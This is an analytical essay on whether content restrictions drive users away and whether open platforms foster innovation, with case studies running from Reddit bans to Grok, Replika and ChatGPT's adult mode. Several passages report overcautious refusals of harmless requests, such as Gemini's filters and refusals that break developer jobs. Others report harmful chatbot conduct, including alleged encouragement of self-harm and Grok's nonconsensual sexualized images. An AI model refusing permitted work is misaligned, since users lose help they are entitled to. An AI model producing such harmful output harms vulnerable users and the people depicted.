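Members of ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum, had posted the most in their forum but were the least likely to leave Reddit after the ban. They could still find plenty of left-wing discussion on Reddit. The_Donald's members already had their own site to move to, and more than twice as large a share of them left. These explanations are guesses, since there were only five communities, but what people could still do on Reddit seems to have affected whether they left at least as much as the loss of their forum did.

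The number of comments someone posts in a forum may also be a bad measure of how much it matters to them. A person might post jokes all over Reddit but care about only one forum, where people give thoughtful answers to serious questions. On Tumblr, the 22% of users who consumed adult content included people who followed one explicit blog and people who had built a social life around adult content. Two users with the same browsing history could react to a ban in opposite ways.

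A ready alternative, on the same platform or elsewhere, makes leaving easier. When Reddit banned Incels, some of its members could move to Braincels, which Reddit didn't ban until later. This may be part of why so few people posted on the new Incels website. Fan-fiction writers had to wait more than two years after LiveJournal's suspensions for their archive to open. Pornography sites couldn't replace Tumblr blogs where people also talked about television and their own lives, although Tumblr's chief executive was right that the internet had plenty of sites with adult content.

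An alternative also has to offer what people need from the old service. In July 2023 Reddit's new charges forced several popular third-party apps to close, but their users could switch to Reddit's official app. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025) found that 22% of the people who had used such apps left Reddit for good, compared with 15.6% after the mass ban, though the two studies chose their users differently. Among people who had publicly threatened to leave, 45% did. The closures had no discernible effect on overall activity on Reddit.

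A threat to leave over new rules is some evidence that a user will leave. Users who made one were about twice as likely to go as the average user of these apps, but only 45% of them left. Someone who predicted Reddit's future from its angriest posts that summer would have expected far more damage than it suffered.

Where people's contacts went explains many of the remaining differences, since anyone who wanted to leave had to consider what everyone else would do. The_Donald's moderators moved the whole community to one address, but fewer than half as many people posted there each day as before. Tumblr's users had no single destination, and a year later some were still trying to find their old friends. Bluesky attracted enough people to start many conversations, but not enough politicians and journalists to make X unnecessary.

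After a content ban, people may try another assistant more readily than the departures from Reddit and Tumblr suggest, because someone who uses an assistant privately has no contacts to bring along. They may also be less likely to close their old accounts, since they can use two assistants at once.

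## Whether open platforms produce more innovation

The claim that open platforms produce more innovation is mainly about who may build on a system, so testing it means counting new products and uses and finding out who made them. Bans and migrations are instead evidence about the effects of restricting what people may post.

### Zittrain's argument

Zittrain starts from the premise that companies are bad at predicting what people will want. Firms that thought in terms of adding machines could easily have seen the spreadsheet as just a better one and missed its other uses. On a personal computer, a company could write a program based on a guess about demand, but a customer could also hire someone to write it, or the person who needed it could write it alone. Word-processing software on ordinary PCs beat machines built only for word processing, although IBM had been making such machines since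 the Second World War.

Some invented numbers show why this could matter so much. Suppose that each person who tinkers with a system has a probability *p* of discovering a certain valuable use. If *n* people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up with a successful innovation, a company with 100 engineers has about a 1% chance of producing at least one. With 100,000 outsiders trying, the chance is above 99.9%, even if the platform's owner rejects a fifth of their ideas at random. The owner does much more damage by always rejecting one kind of use, or by making approval so uncertain that few people try.

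Large numbers of tinkerers aren't enough, though. *The Generative Pattern* (2008), a chapter of Zittrain's book on the future of the internet, lists five conditions for a generative system:

- *Leverage*: it makes difficult jobs easier.
- *Adaptability*: people can turn it to purposes its makers didn't plan.
- *Ease of mastery*: many people can learn to use and change it.
- *Accessibility*: they can get hold of it, along with the information they need to build on it.
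- *Transferability*: an expert's improvement can spread easily to people who aren't experts.

Zittrain's list doesn't include free source code. The TiVo television recorder runs on Linux, whose code anyone may copy, but it is nearly impossible to make a TiVo run a program the company hasn't chosen. He also concedes that specialized tools are often safer and better at their one job.

*Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (Internet Governance Project, 2008) calls generativity too ill-defined to guide policy. One risk is that people call a system generative only after it has succeeded. The five conditions for generativity reduce that risk because people can check them in advance, but they give no rule for weighing a gain in one against a loss in another.

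Zittrain worried that openness would undermine itself. A computer that runs anyone's program will also run a virus, and people who have lost their files to one begin to distrust all new software. They then ask for machines that limit the damage, and both companies and governments are happy to supply the limits. He suggested computers with a "safe" mode for trusted programs and an "experimental" mode for everything else. Something similar happened on Usenet, where the lack of controls let in spam and volunteers began canceling other people's posts.

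### Access and control in handheld computers

The best measurement comes from Kevin Boudreau, who distinguished two ways an owner can open a platform. The owner can let outsiders build products for it or give up some control of the platform itself.

*Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) compares how fast new devices appeared for 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004, under owners with different policies on openness. Some owners made every device that ran their operating system, while others licensed outside manufacturers. A few also shared control of the operating system, as the British company Psion did when it set up Symbian jointly with phone makers.

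Giving outside manufacturers more access to a platform sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on the degree of access and how the platform's owner granted it. When owners also gave up control, development sped up further, but this additional effect was about a tenth as large.

Owners could therefore get most of the gain while keeping control, which weakens the strongest versions of the openness claim. The study doesn't compare systems that required permission with systems that didn't, because manufacturers generally needed a license. Boudreau also counted new devices, some of which do little that old ones didn't. Owners didn't open their systems at random, either. An owner who expected demand to rise had a good reason to bring in more manufacturers, so some of the extra devices might have appeared anyway.

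An earlier paper on handheld computers, *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, adds that systemic innovations, which change many parts of a product at once, clearly benefited from tight, integrated control. Outsiders can design a better keyboard for someone else's device, but they can't easily redesign its chips, software and screen together.

### Minitel and the web

Minitel was the French telephone administration's online service. From the early 1980s the administration gave households free terminals, at first to replace the printed directory. Companies ran services on their own computers, and callers paid by the minute on their phone bills. The administration kept a share and passed the rest to the companies, so even a small service could earn money long before people trusted websites with their credit cards.

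A company needed approval to offer a service, and the terminals couldn't run outsiders' programs. But content rules were fairly loose, and sexual chat services became notorious and advertised on posters. Chat itself was unplanned. The usual account is that it began when users of a Strasbourg newspaper's service took over a function meant for technical help.

In the mid-1990s Minitel had about 25,000 services, roughly as many as the web had sites in 1995. It reached that number in a single country while requiring approval for services, probably because it solved the problem of payment. But within three years the web had millions of sites, and Minitel had stopped growing before it closed in 2012.

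Freedom to build is a better explanation for the web's victory over Minitel than loose content rules, since Minitel tolerated sexual chat. Anyone with a connected computer could start a website or write a new browser without asking permission. But the web also had color pictures and a worldwide audience, so comparing the two systems can't show how much of the difference came from that freedom.

Gopher, a system of menus from the University of Minnesota, is a closer match. Like the web, it ran on the internet, and in early 1993 it was the more popular of the two. That spring the university announced that it would charge some users of its server software, while CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began, gave up its rights to the web's code. Developers moved to the web. Content rules played no part in the shift, because neither institution policed what people published. Mosaic, an attractive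 web browser released the same year, probably helped the web at least as much as the fee hurt Gopher.

America Online's (AOL's) loss of publishers to the web fits the same pattern. *The End of the Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2009) groups AOL with CompuServe and Prodigy as gated communities that incumbents backed while new technologies came from "obscure backwaters". But AOL lost its customers largely to broadband, as described earlier.

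### Nupedia and Wikipedia

In March 2000 Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia. Volunteers, preferably experts, wrote the articles, and each article had to pass a seven-step review before publication. Nupedia finished about a dozen articles in its first year. In January 2001 the founders opened Wikipedia as a side project to supply Nupedia with drafts. Anyone could write or change an article there, and their work appeared immediately. Wikipedia had around 20,000 articles within a year, and Nupedia closed in 2003.

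This is the cleanest comparison of the three. Nupedia and Wikipedia had the same founders and the same subject, drew on many of the same volunteers, and let people copy their text freely. Both also asked for neutral writing, so Wikipedia won by removing the wait for approval rather than by allowing opinions or obscenity that Nupedia banned.

Comparing article counts overstates the difference, because many of Wikipedia's early entries were short and poor, while Nupedia's had passed review. But even if one Nupedia article were worth a hundred of Wikipedia's, Wikipedia would have produced more than ten times as much. Wikipedia also drew some of its first writers from Nupedia's mailing list, so a wiki without that start might have grown more slowly.

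*Wikipedia and the Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006 draft) opens its discussion with Drachten, a Dutch town of 45,000 that had removed nearly all its road signs and become safer. Drivers still had to yield to traffic from the right, and the town still towed cars that got in the way. Wikipedia likewise kept rules and enforced them after people had acted. As the site grew, enforcement increased and probably drove away some newcomers.

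Wikipedia also didn't need an open platform. *The Generative Pattern* notes that nothing technical stopped CompuServe from building something similar for its subscribers. But CompuServe's managers would have had to think of it and approve it, while Wales and Sanger could start Wikipedia without asking anyone.

### Phones before and after app stores

The iPhone, which Grimmelmann and Ohm called the villain of Zittrain's story, went on to produce the most awkward evidence against him.

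Before 2008, owners of Palm and Windows Mobile phones could install programs from almost anywhere. But they had to find a program on a website, pay an unfamiliar seller for it and often copy it to the phone from a computer, so most never bothered. Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps. Apple checked every one, banned pornography and took 30% of the price. Within nine months, customers had downloaded a billion apps.

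In Zittrain's terms, phones became less accessible to developers, who now needed Apple's consent, but improvements became far more transferable to ordinary users. The second change seems to have mattered more. Instagram, for example, launched on the iPhone in 2010 and did not reach Android phones until 2012. Outsiders wrote most of the successful apps, so the App Store supports the claim that outsiders are an important source of innovation, but it is evidence against the claim that requiring approval stops them from inventing things.

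Google's Android is the natural comparison because its code is open source and owners can install apps from outside Google's store. *Platform Ecosystems* (2017) reports that the more open system attracted more app development but brought in less revenue on the core platform. Android also ran on much cheaper phones, which gave developers another reason to choose it. Google's own store also bans pornography, so any advantage Android had came from the freedom to build and the number of customers.

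Nobody can count the apps that developers never wrote because they expected Apple to refuse them. *Platform Ecosystems* cites research on iPhone owners who disabled their phones while trying to run unapproved apps, so some people wanted more than Apple allowed. Going by the invented numbers above, Apple's occasional mistaken refusals probably prevented little innovation, because other developers would try similar ideas. A rule against an entire category, such as programs that compete with Apple's own functions, could have prevented far more.

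### Does pornography drive new technology?

If pornography reliably drove new technology, loose content rules could encourage innovation even without giving anyone more freedom to build. The usual example is home video, but people could buy pornographic films on Sony's Betamax as well as on VHS, contrary to the common story that VHS won because Sony kept pornography off its tapes. VHS tapes also recorded for longer, and more manufacturers made VHS machines.

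Several pornography studios chose HD DVD over Sony's Blu-ray in 2007, but Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the following year. People who cite VHS as evidence that the pornography industry picks winning formats seldom mention this counterexample. A fair test would list every new format that the industry adopted early and check whether those formats did better than the others, but there doesn't seem to be a good list of that kind.

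The claim is more believable if it concerns early revenue. Some customers will pay for pornography when a medium is still slow, expensive and ugly, and their money can keep a service going until other customers arrive. Sexual chat earned money for Minitel and AOL. Even Wikipedia benefited a little, because Bomis, the web company that funded both Nupedia and Wikipedia, sold erotic photographs among other things. But paying for a technology early is different from inventing it. Netscape was serving online commerce in general when it developed the encryption that made card payments safer on the web, although pornography sites were quick to use it.

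This suggests that allowing erotica might bring in early revenue for an assistant, but it's weak evidence that it would also make the assistant a better platform for innovation.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight AI models give builders more freedom than Windows or Android did. A developer can change the model itself, run it without telling anybody and keep using it even if the maker goes bankrupt. But open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, and several researchers have measured how long they lag behind.

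*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

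Other measurements give longer lags for open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in data from January to May 2026, after an earlier estimate of three months. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private.

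| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

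The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* treats the same model as the first open one to catch GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models may, deliberately or not, fit them to tests they can see. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on these.

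The openness claim can still hold despite a lag of several months, because a model only has to be good enough for what someone wants to try. Early PCs were much weaker than the large computers of their day, and people still found more new uses for them.

### What people have built on them

Raw counts of what people have built are not very informative. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its open-weight Qwen family. Most of those presumably have few users, and the test of openness counts only uses that other people adopt. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

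Following particular inventions is slower but more informative. In August 2022 researchers at Google and Boston University published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person or pet from a few photographs. They had developed it on Imagen, a Google model that outsiders couldn't use. Within weeks, programmers had adapted it to Stable Diffusion, whose weights had just become public, and it spread from there. In 2023 Stanford researchers built ControlNet directly on Stable Diffusion to let users guide a picture with a sketch or a pose. With a closed model, they couldn't have made the changes they needed.

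With language models, new abilities have more often started in closed laboratories. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight one, R1, the following January. These are only a few cases, and others might give a different impression.

Lambert's account suggests that people pay for the most capable closed model when a task is new and difficult, and that costs fall sharply once an open model can do it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts growing use of open models for repetitive automation. If that's right, many uses will begin on closed models and become common on open ones. Open models aren't always cheaper, though. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1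 Pro* (2026).

The largest open-weight models are also too big for most people to run themselves. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people must therefore use it through a company that hosts it, and that company can set its own rules. But they can switch to another host without changing models, so no single company can block a use by itself.

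Zittrain's warning applies here too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in one evaluation. Its maker can't impose rules on copies that people have already downloaded, but a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious security flaws came to light in October 2026. The flaws alone don't show that open models were to blame, since closed models were better at this work, but governments could restrict open models even if most abuse doesn't come from them.

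### The mathematics of 2026

Closed laboratories produced some of the most impressive innovations of 2026. The New York Times reported that in October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

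These results are strong evidence against any claim that innovation needs open systems, because the people outside these companies who might have experimented with the models had no access to them. The results also fit Boudreau's finding about systemic innovation, since training a leading model means coordinating chips, data and software under one management.

These results are weaker evidence about what would have happened if outsiders had been able to use the same models. Perhaps a thousand mathematicians would have found more, or found it sooner. The companies also had far more computing power than almost anyone else, so the comparison can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of money. Nor can the results show whether looser content rules lead to more innovation, because even a very restricted assistant will help with topology.

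### Building on a restricted model

Most developers use an arrangement that falls between open weights and a model kept in-house. OpenAI and Anthropic let them send requests to closed models for a fee and build products on the answers. The companies control the model, set its price and decide which requests to refuse. This arrangement is close to the policy that produced most of the gain in Boudreau's data.

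An AI model that developers build on resembles Windows more than the App Store in one way, because a developer normally doesn't submit each product for approval. But the model's provider has more control than Microsoft did. Microsoft couldn't change how an old copy of Windows behaved on a customer's computer, while a provider can retire the model, raise its price or make it refuse requests that it answered the week before. The provider may also start selling a product that competes with a developer's successful one.

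Refusals can do more harm to a developer's product than to a person chatting. Suppose a program sends 50 requests to complete one job, and the model wrongly refuses one request in 200. About 22% of jobs will then hit at least one refusal (1 − 0.995^50). A person could rephrase the question, but a program may stop unless its developer has planned for refusals.

Such errors probably make little difference to innovation if they fall at random across millions of requests, because developers can retry and many people are working on similar ideas. Innovation is at greater risk in subjects that a provider consistently refuses, such as sexual material and parts of security research and biology. Developers working on these subjects can ask the provider for an exception or use an open-weight model, though in cybersecurity open-weight models are about half a year behind.

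## AI products that tightened or loosened their rules

A provider can change overnight what its AI model refuses, and several have done so publicly since 2021. Comparing a product's users before and after such a change would help show its effects, but companies seldom publish figures on who joined or left, so the record consists mostly of news reports, complaints and company statements.

Journalists are also more likely to cover rule changes that go badly. Suppose AI companies make 100 changes to their rules and 10 go badly. If journalists cover 8 of those 10 and 1 of the other 90, readers will see nine cases, eight of them failures, even though only 10% of all the changes failed.

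In December 2025, Anthropic described a crisis banner for Claude that shows users where to find help when software detects signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation. The banner caused no visible trouble, and a restriction that works this smoothly would rarely make the news. Anthropic also ran its own tests of how its models handled the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of messages that involved a clear risk, and refused only 0.075% of harmless ones, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. In longer conversations it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The tests don't measure whether anybody stopped using Claude.

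### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type whatever they like and an AI model continues the story. Its maker, a small company called Latitude, was renting its most capable model from OpenAI. OpenAI found players generating sexual stories involving children and told Latitude to act. In April 2021 Latitude added a filter against such stories and said its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged.

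The filter made the same kind of mistake as Prodigy's word scanner. Wired reported that a player had set it off by mentioning an 8-year-old laptop. Players were also angry that strangers might read stories they had thought were private, and some canceled their subscriptions. A security researcher who had found a way to read players' stories estimated that 31% of a sample of 188,000 were sexually explicit. Many players who had written nothing about children therefore had reason to worry about moderators reading their work.

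Some former players released a competitor that June, NovelAI, which they had built on an open-weight model. Over the summer, Latitude said its staff would stop moderating unpublished stories, and the company later moved to models from other developers.

AI Dungeon is the clearest example here of restrictions driving people to an open-weight model, and it took only about two months. How many players moved is unknown, and AI Dungeon survived. Players objected to the filter's mistakes and the loss of privacy as well as to the rule itself. A more accurate filter that reported nothing to anyone might have caused much less anger.

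### Replika

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, its AI companion app. The feature had been one of the attractions of Replika's $69.99-a-year subscription. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the change was for safety.

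Many Replika users said their companion's whole personality had changed and become cold overnight. Moderators of a Reddit forum about the app posted suicide prevention contacts. Reuters reported that about 250,000 of the app's 2 million users paid for it. If these subscribers all paid the annual price, Luka received about $17.5 million a year from them.

In late March Kuyda let only people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version. A few months later Luka released a separate app, Blush, for romantic and sexual conversation. The Italian authority fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025.

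Restoring erotic conversations only for Replika's earlier customers makes commercial sense if losing a feature angers people more than never being offered it. A newcomer has lost nothing, while an existing subscriber may have lost what felt like a relationship. The backlash is good evidence that withdrawing a feature can hurt people, but a company relying on it would probably overestimate how many new customers would choose an app for that feature. It also suggests that companies planning to restrict an assistant should do so at launch, before anybody depends on it.

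### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters starting November 25. According to Fortune (2025), the company attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating how chatbots from seven companies affected children.

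Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. In a second lawsuit, two Texas families accused the company of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. They said a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

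Character.AI tried milder measures before the ban. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and later gave parents reports on how much time their children spent on the service. In the weeks before the ban took effect, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day, and afterward it offered them interactive stories instead. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, though that figure depends on people giving their real age. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

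The company gave up some of its users because keeping them had become legally dangerous. That fits the earlier argument that liability is a stronger reason to restrict an assistant than to restrict a forum, but it isn't evidence that restrictions attract users.

By March 2026, at least eight lawsuits against OpenAI alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

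### Claude's age limit

In September 2026, *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, reported that Anthropic had made Claude unavailable to minors that week. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, already required users to be at least 18. The Miami Herald explains that for most people the rule had been in the fine print.

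Anthropic changed how it enforced its adults-only rule. In December 2025 it said that users had to confirm they were adults when they opened an account. Its software flagged anyone who mentioned being a minor, and the company disabled accounts once it confirmed that they belonged to minors. It was also developing software to detect subtler signs that a user was underage. In April 2026 it said that some users would have to upload a government identity document and take a live selfie, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. A privacy policy covering these checks took effect on July 8.

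Anthropic's stated reason is that younger people face a higher risk of harm from talking to chatbots. New state and national age-check laws were also pushing companies in this direction.

Some users reacted angrily, mostly to the identity checks. One commenter quoted by The AI Downside pointed out that Claude couldn't work out his full name and address from his questions, but that Anthropic would learn them from his ID. Another wrote that if the company demanded ID, "I'll simply cancel and use an open model". He also said he barely used his subscription anymore, so he had little to lose by canceling. When Reddit's new charges forced several popular apps to shut down in 2023, fewer than half of the users who had threatened to leave did so.

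Anthropic responded to anger about its privacy policy through an engineer, who said the checks applied only to a small subset of users. The company does let other organizations build products for minors on its models, but tells them to add safeguards such as age verification and content filtering.

This policy doesn't change what Claude will discuss with adults, so those who leave over it would be objecting to giving up their privacy. The law may require even the provider of a permissive assistant to check ages.

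### Gemini in August 2026

The evidence that Google tightened the rules of its Gemini app in August 2026 is weak. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) attributes the refusals to an update from about August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users complained that Gemini stopped partway through ordinary stories. Some said a mention of blood could bring up a crisis helpline, and one said Gemini had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

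In a user's test of 26 cases, the filters seemed to block harmless character descriptions but let through explicit drawings. The blog dates the test both August 9 and September 9, but the later date can't be right because the blog's article appeared a day earlier. If August 9 is correct, the test came before the update.

In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another writer says they found freedom and control in Gemini 2.5 after OpenAI's GPT had started to get worse. They were happy with Gemini 3.0, but said the next update had ruined it. This complaint probably also refers to an earlier change, since reviewers were already discussing Gemini 3.5 in June. It is still a useful example of someone who valued an assistant for the freedom it gave, then became unhappy when its filters seemed to tighten.

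The app's average rating on Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86 in the reviews that followed the update, a drop of 0.80. This is the best figure in the story, but MWM, an app-tracking company, recorded a drop of 0.79 after an update in June, when reviewers complained about errors rather than filters. One Reddit user said Gemini had invented a list of cars for sale. If errors can lower an app's rating as much as stricter filters can, a fall in ratings can't show which of the two annoyed people.

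Lifetime ratings are even less informative. AppFollow's *Google Gemini* page, which lists a September 23 update, shows the app with 4.7 stars from about 2.27 million reviews on Apple's US store. Another 10,000 one-star reviews would have lowered that average only to about 4.68.

Google doesn't appear to have explained or reversed the change. Some people evidently got more refusals from Gemini that summer, but they can't tell from outside whether Google had adopted stricter rules or its filters had become worse at applying the old ones.

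### Grok's looser rules

Elon Musk's xAI deliberately gave Grok looser rules than its larger rivals had. In July 2025 it introduced a flirtatious animated companion called Ani, and in August it released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't offer these features.

Around the end of December, people on X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis without their consent. Grok posted the results publicly and, by the estimates mentioned earlier, produced millions of sexualized images within days. The total shows heavy use of the feature, but it is weak evidence of how many people wanted it, because a single user can request hundreds of images.

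On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This did little to satisfy critics, since subscribers could still edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Apple was also threatening to remove the app from its store. Within a week, xAI said it would block such edits.

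The European Union then banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. The National Law Review traces it to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July.

Laws like this narrow the gap between restricted and permissive assistants, because each new ban adds to what the permissive ones must refuse. Grok's scandal was mostly about pictures of real people who had not consented to them, so it is much weaker evidence about Ani, a fictional character who talks only to people who choose her.

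### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would loosen ChatGPT's rules to allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which cited the Financial Times.

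Loosening an assistant's rules can take technical work, because a company may have to retrain the model as well as rewrite its policy. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and its engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they trained models on sexual content, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and the engineers had difficulty filtering those out.

OpenAI also had difficulty identifying minors. It planned to predict users' ages instead of checking everyone's identity, but the error rate in internal tests was about 10%. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors and the software were wrong about 10% of each group, it would treat 10 minors as adults and 90 adults as minors.

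| True age | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

Ten minors would get access to erotica. Half of the 180 people treated as minors would be adults, who might well be annoyed. OpenAI could give fewer minors the adult version by treating every doubtful case as a minor, but that would restrict even more adults.

Advisers warned OpenAI that sexual conversations could foster unhealthy emotional attachments, and some employees doubted that offering them suited the company's mission. Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats before deciding.

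Some users had been asking for an adult mode for reasons largely unrelated to erotica. On OpenAI's community forum, a paying subscriber said he had spent five months writing a fantasy saga about politics, love and redemption with ChatGPT. He complained that stricter filters had made it nearly impossible to continue. Such users would benefit from fewer mistaken refusals even if OpenAI never allowed explicit sex.

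As of September 6, 2026, ChatGPT's proposed option for adult content still had no launch date, and the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The investors' view is some evidence that erotica would not bring a large assistant much extra money. They had a financial interest in being right, but their forecast was never tested because the feature never launched. Mustafa Suleyman bet that Copilot would gain a wider audience by refusing erotica, but the most obvious test of that bet also never happened, because his largest competitor kept similar restrictions.

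### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI also launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for ages 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI tries to enroll all young users automatically. Enrollment will therefore be a poor measure of how many teenagers wanted it, as Sky's figures were of demand for filters after it turned them on by default.

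OpenAI had already changed its general instructions for how ChatGPT should treat minors, saying that adolescents' development gives them different needs from adults (heise online's *Youth protection*). The lawsuits gave it another reason to act. It said the new version would help teenagers learn and think critically, with stronger protections.

In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens and called it an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who leads the nonprofit's AI programs, told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take three promises from OpenAI's announcements: the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, wouldn't act like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing the homework. He said the product behaved much like the previous version on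 all three. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported failures in five key areas.

The test measured whether the restrictions worked, so it can't show whether parents or teenagers liked the product. But Torney pointed out that a parent wouldn't notice how little had changed, which is a problem with selling safety to parents. They don't see most of their children's conversations, so they can hardly tell whether an assistant is careful or only marketed that way, and they have to rely on outside testers.

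On November 1, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that OpenAI had tightened its rules again. The limits apply even if a question "appears harmless", so a 16-year-old who hunts with her parents or is writing about the First World War could run into them. Refusing her wouldn't count as *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that the provider's own rules allow, because OpenAI's rules now require this caution. A company can therefore lower its measured over-refusal rate by writing stricter rules, without making its users any happier.

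### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Moonshot restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro before release by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Unlike the provider of a closed model, Moonshot couldn't later add refusals to copies that people had already downloaded.

The removal cut the new Kimi model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported when the model came out in October 2026. The share of the test it failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

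The loss also affects defenders, since security firms need many of the same skills as attackers, and a firm can't get better results from Kimi by showing that its purpose is honest. On the other hand, the loss doesn't interrupt users with refusals, though they may never realize that Kimi could have done better.

A month after Moonshot released the weights, Kimi still led the open-weight models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka, so removing the skills didn't end its lead. Nobody knows yet how many developers chose another model because of the removal. Somebody with enough computing power could also train the skills back in, and the test score doesn't measure how expensive that would be.

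### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Parents and regulators usually ask AI companies for more restrictions, but the US Department of Defense wanted fewer. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused to accept any restrictions.

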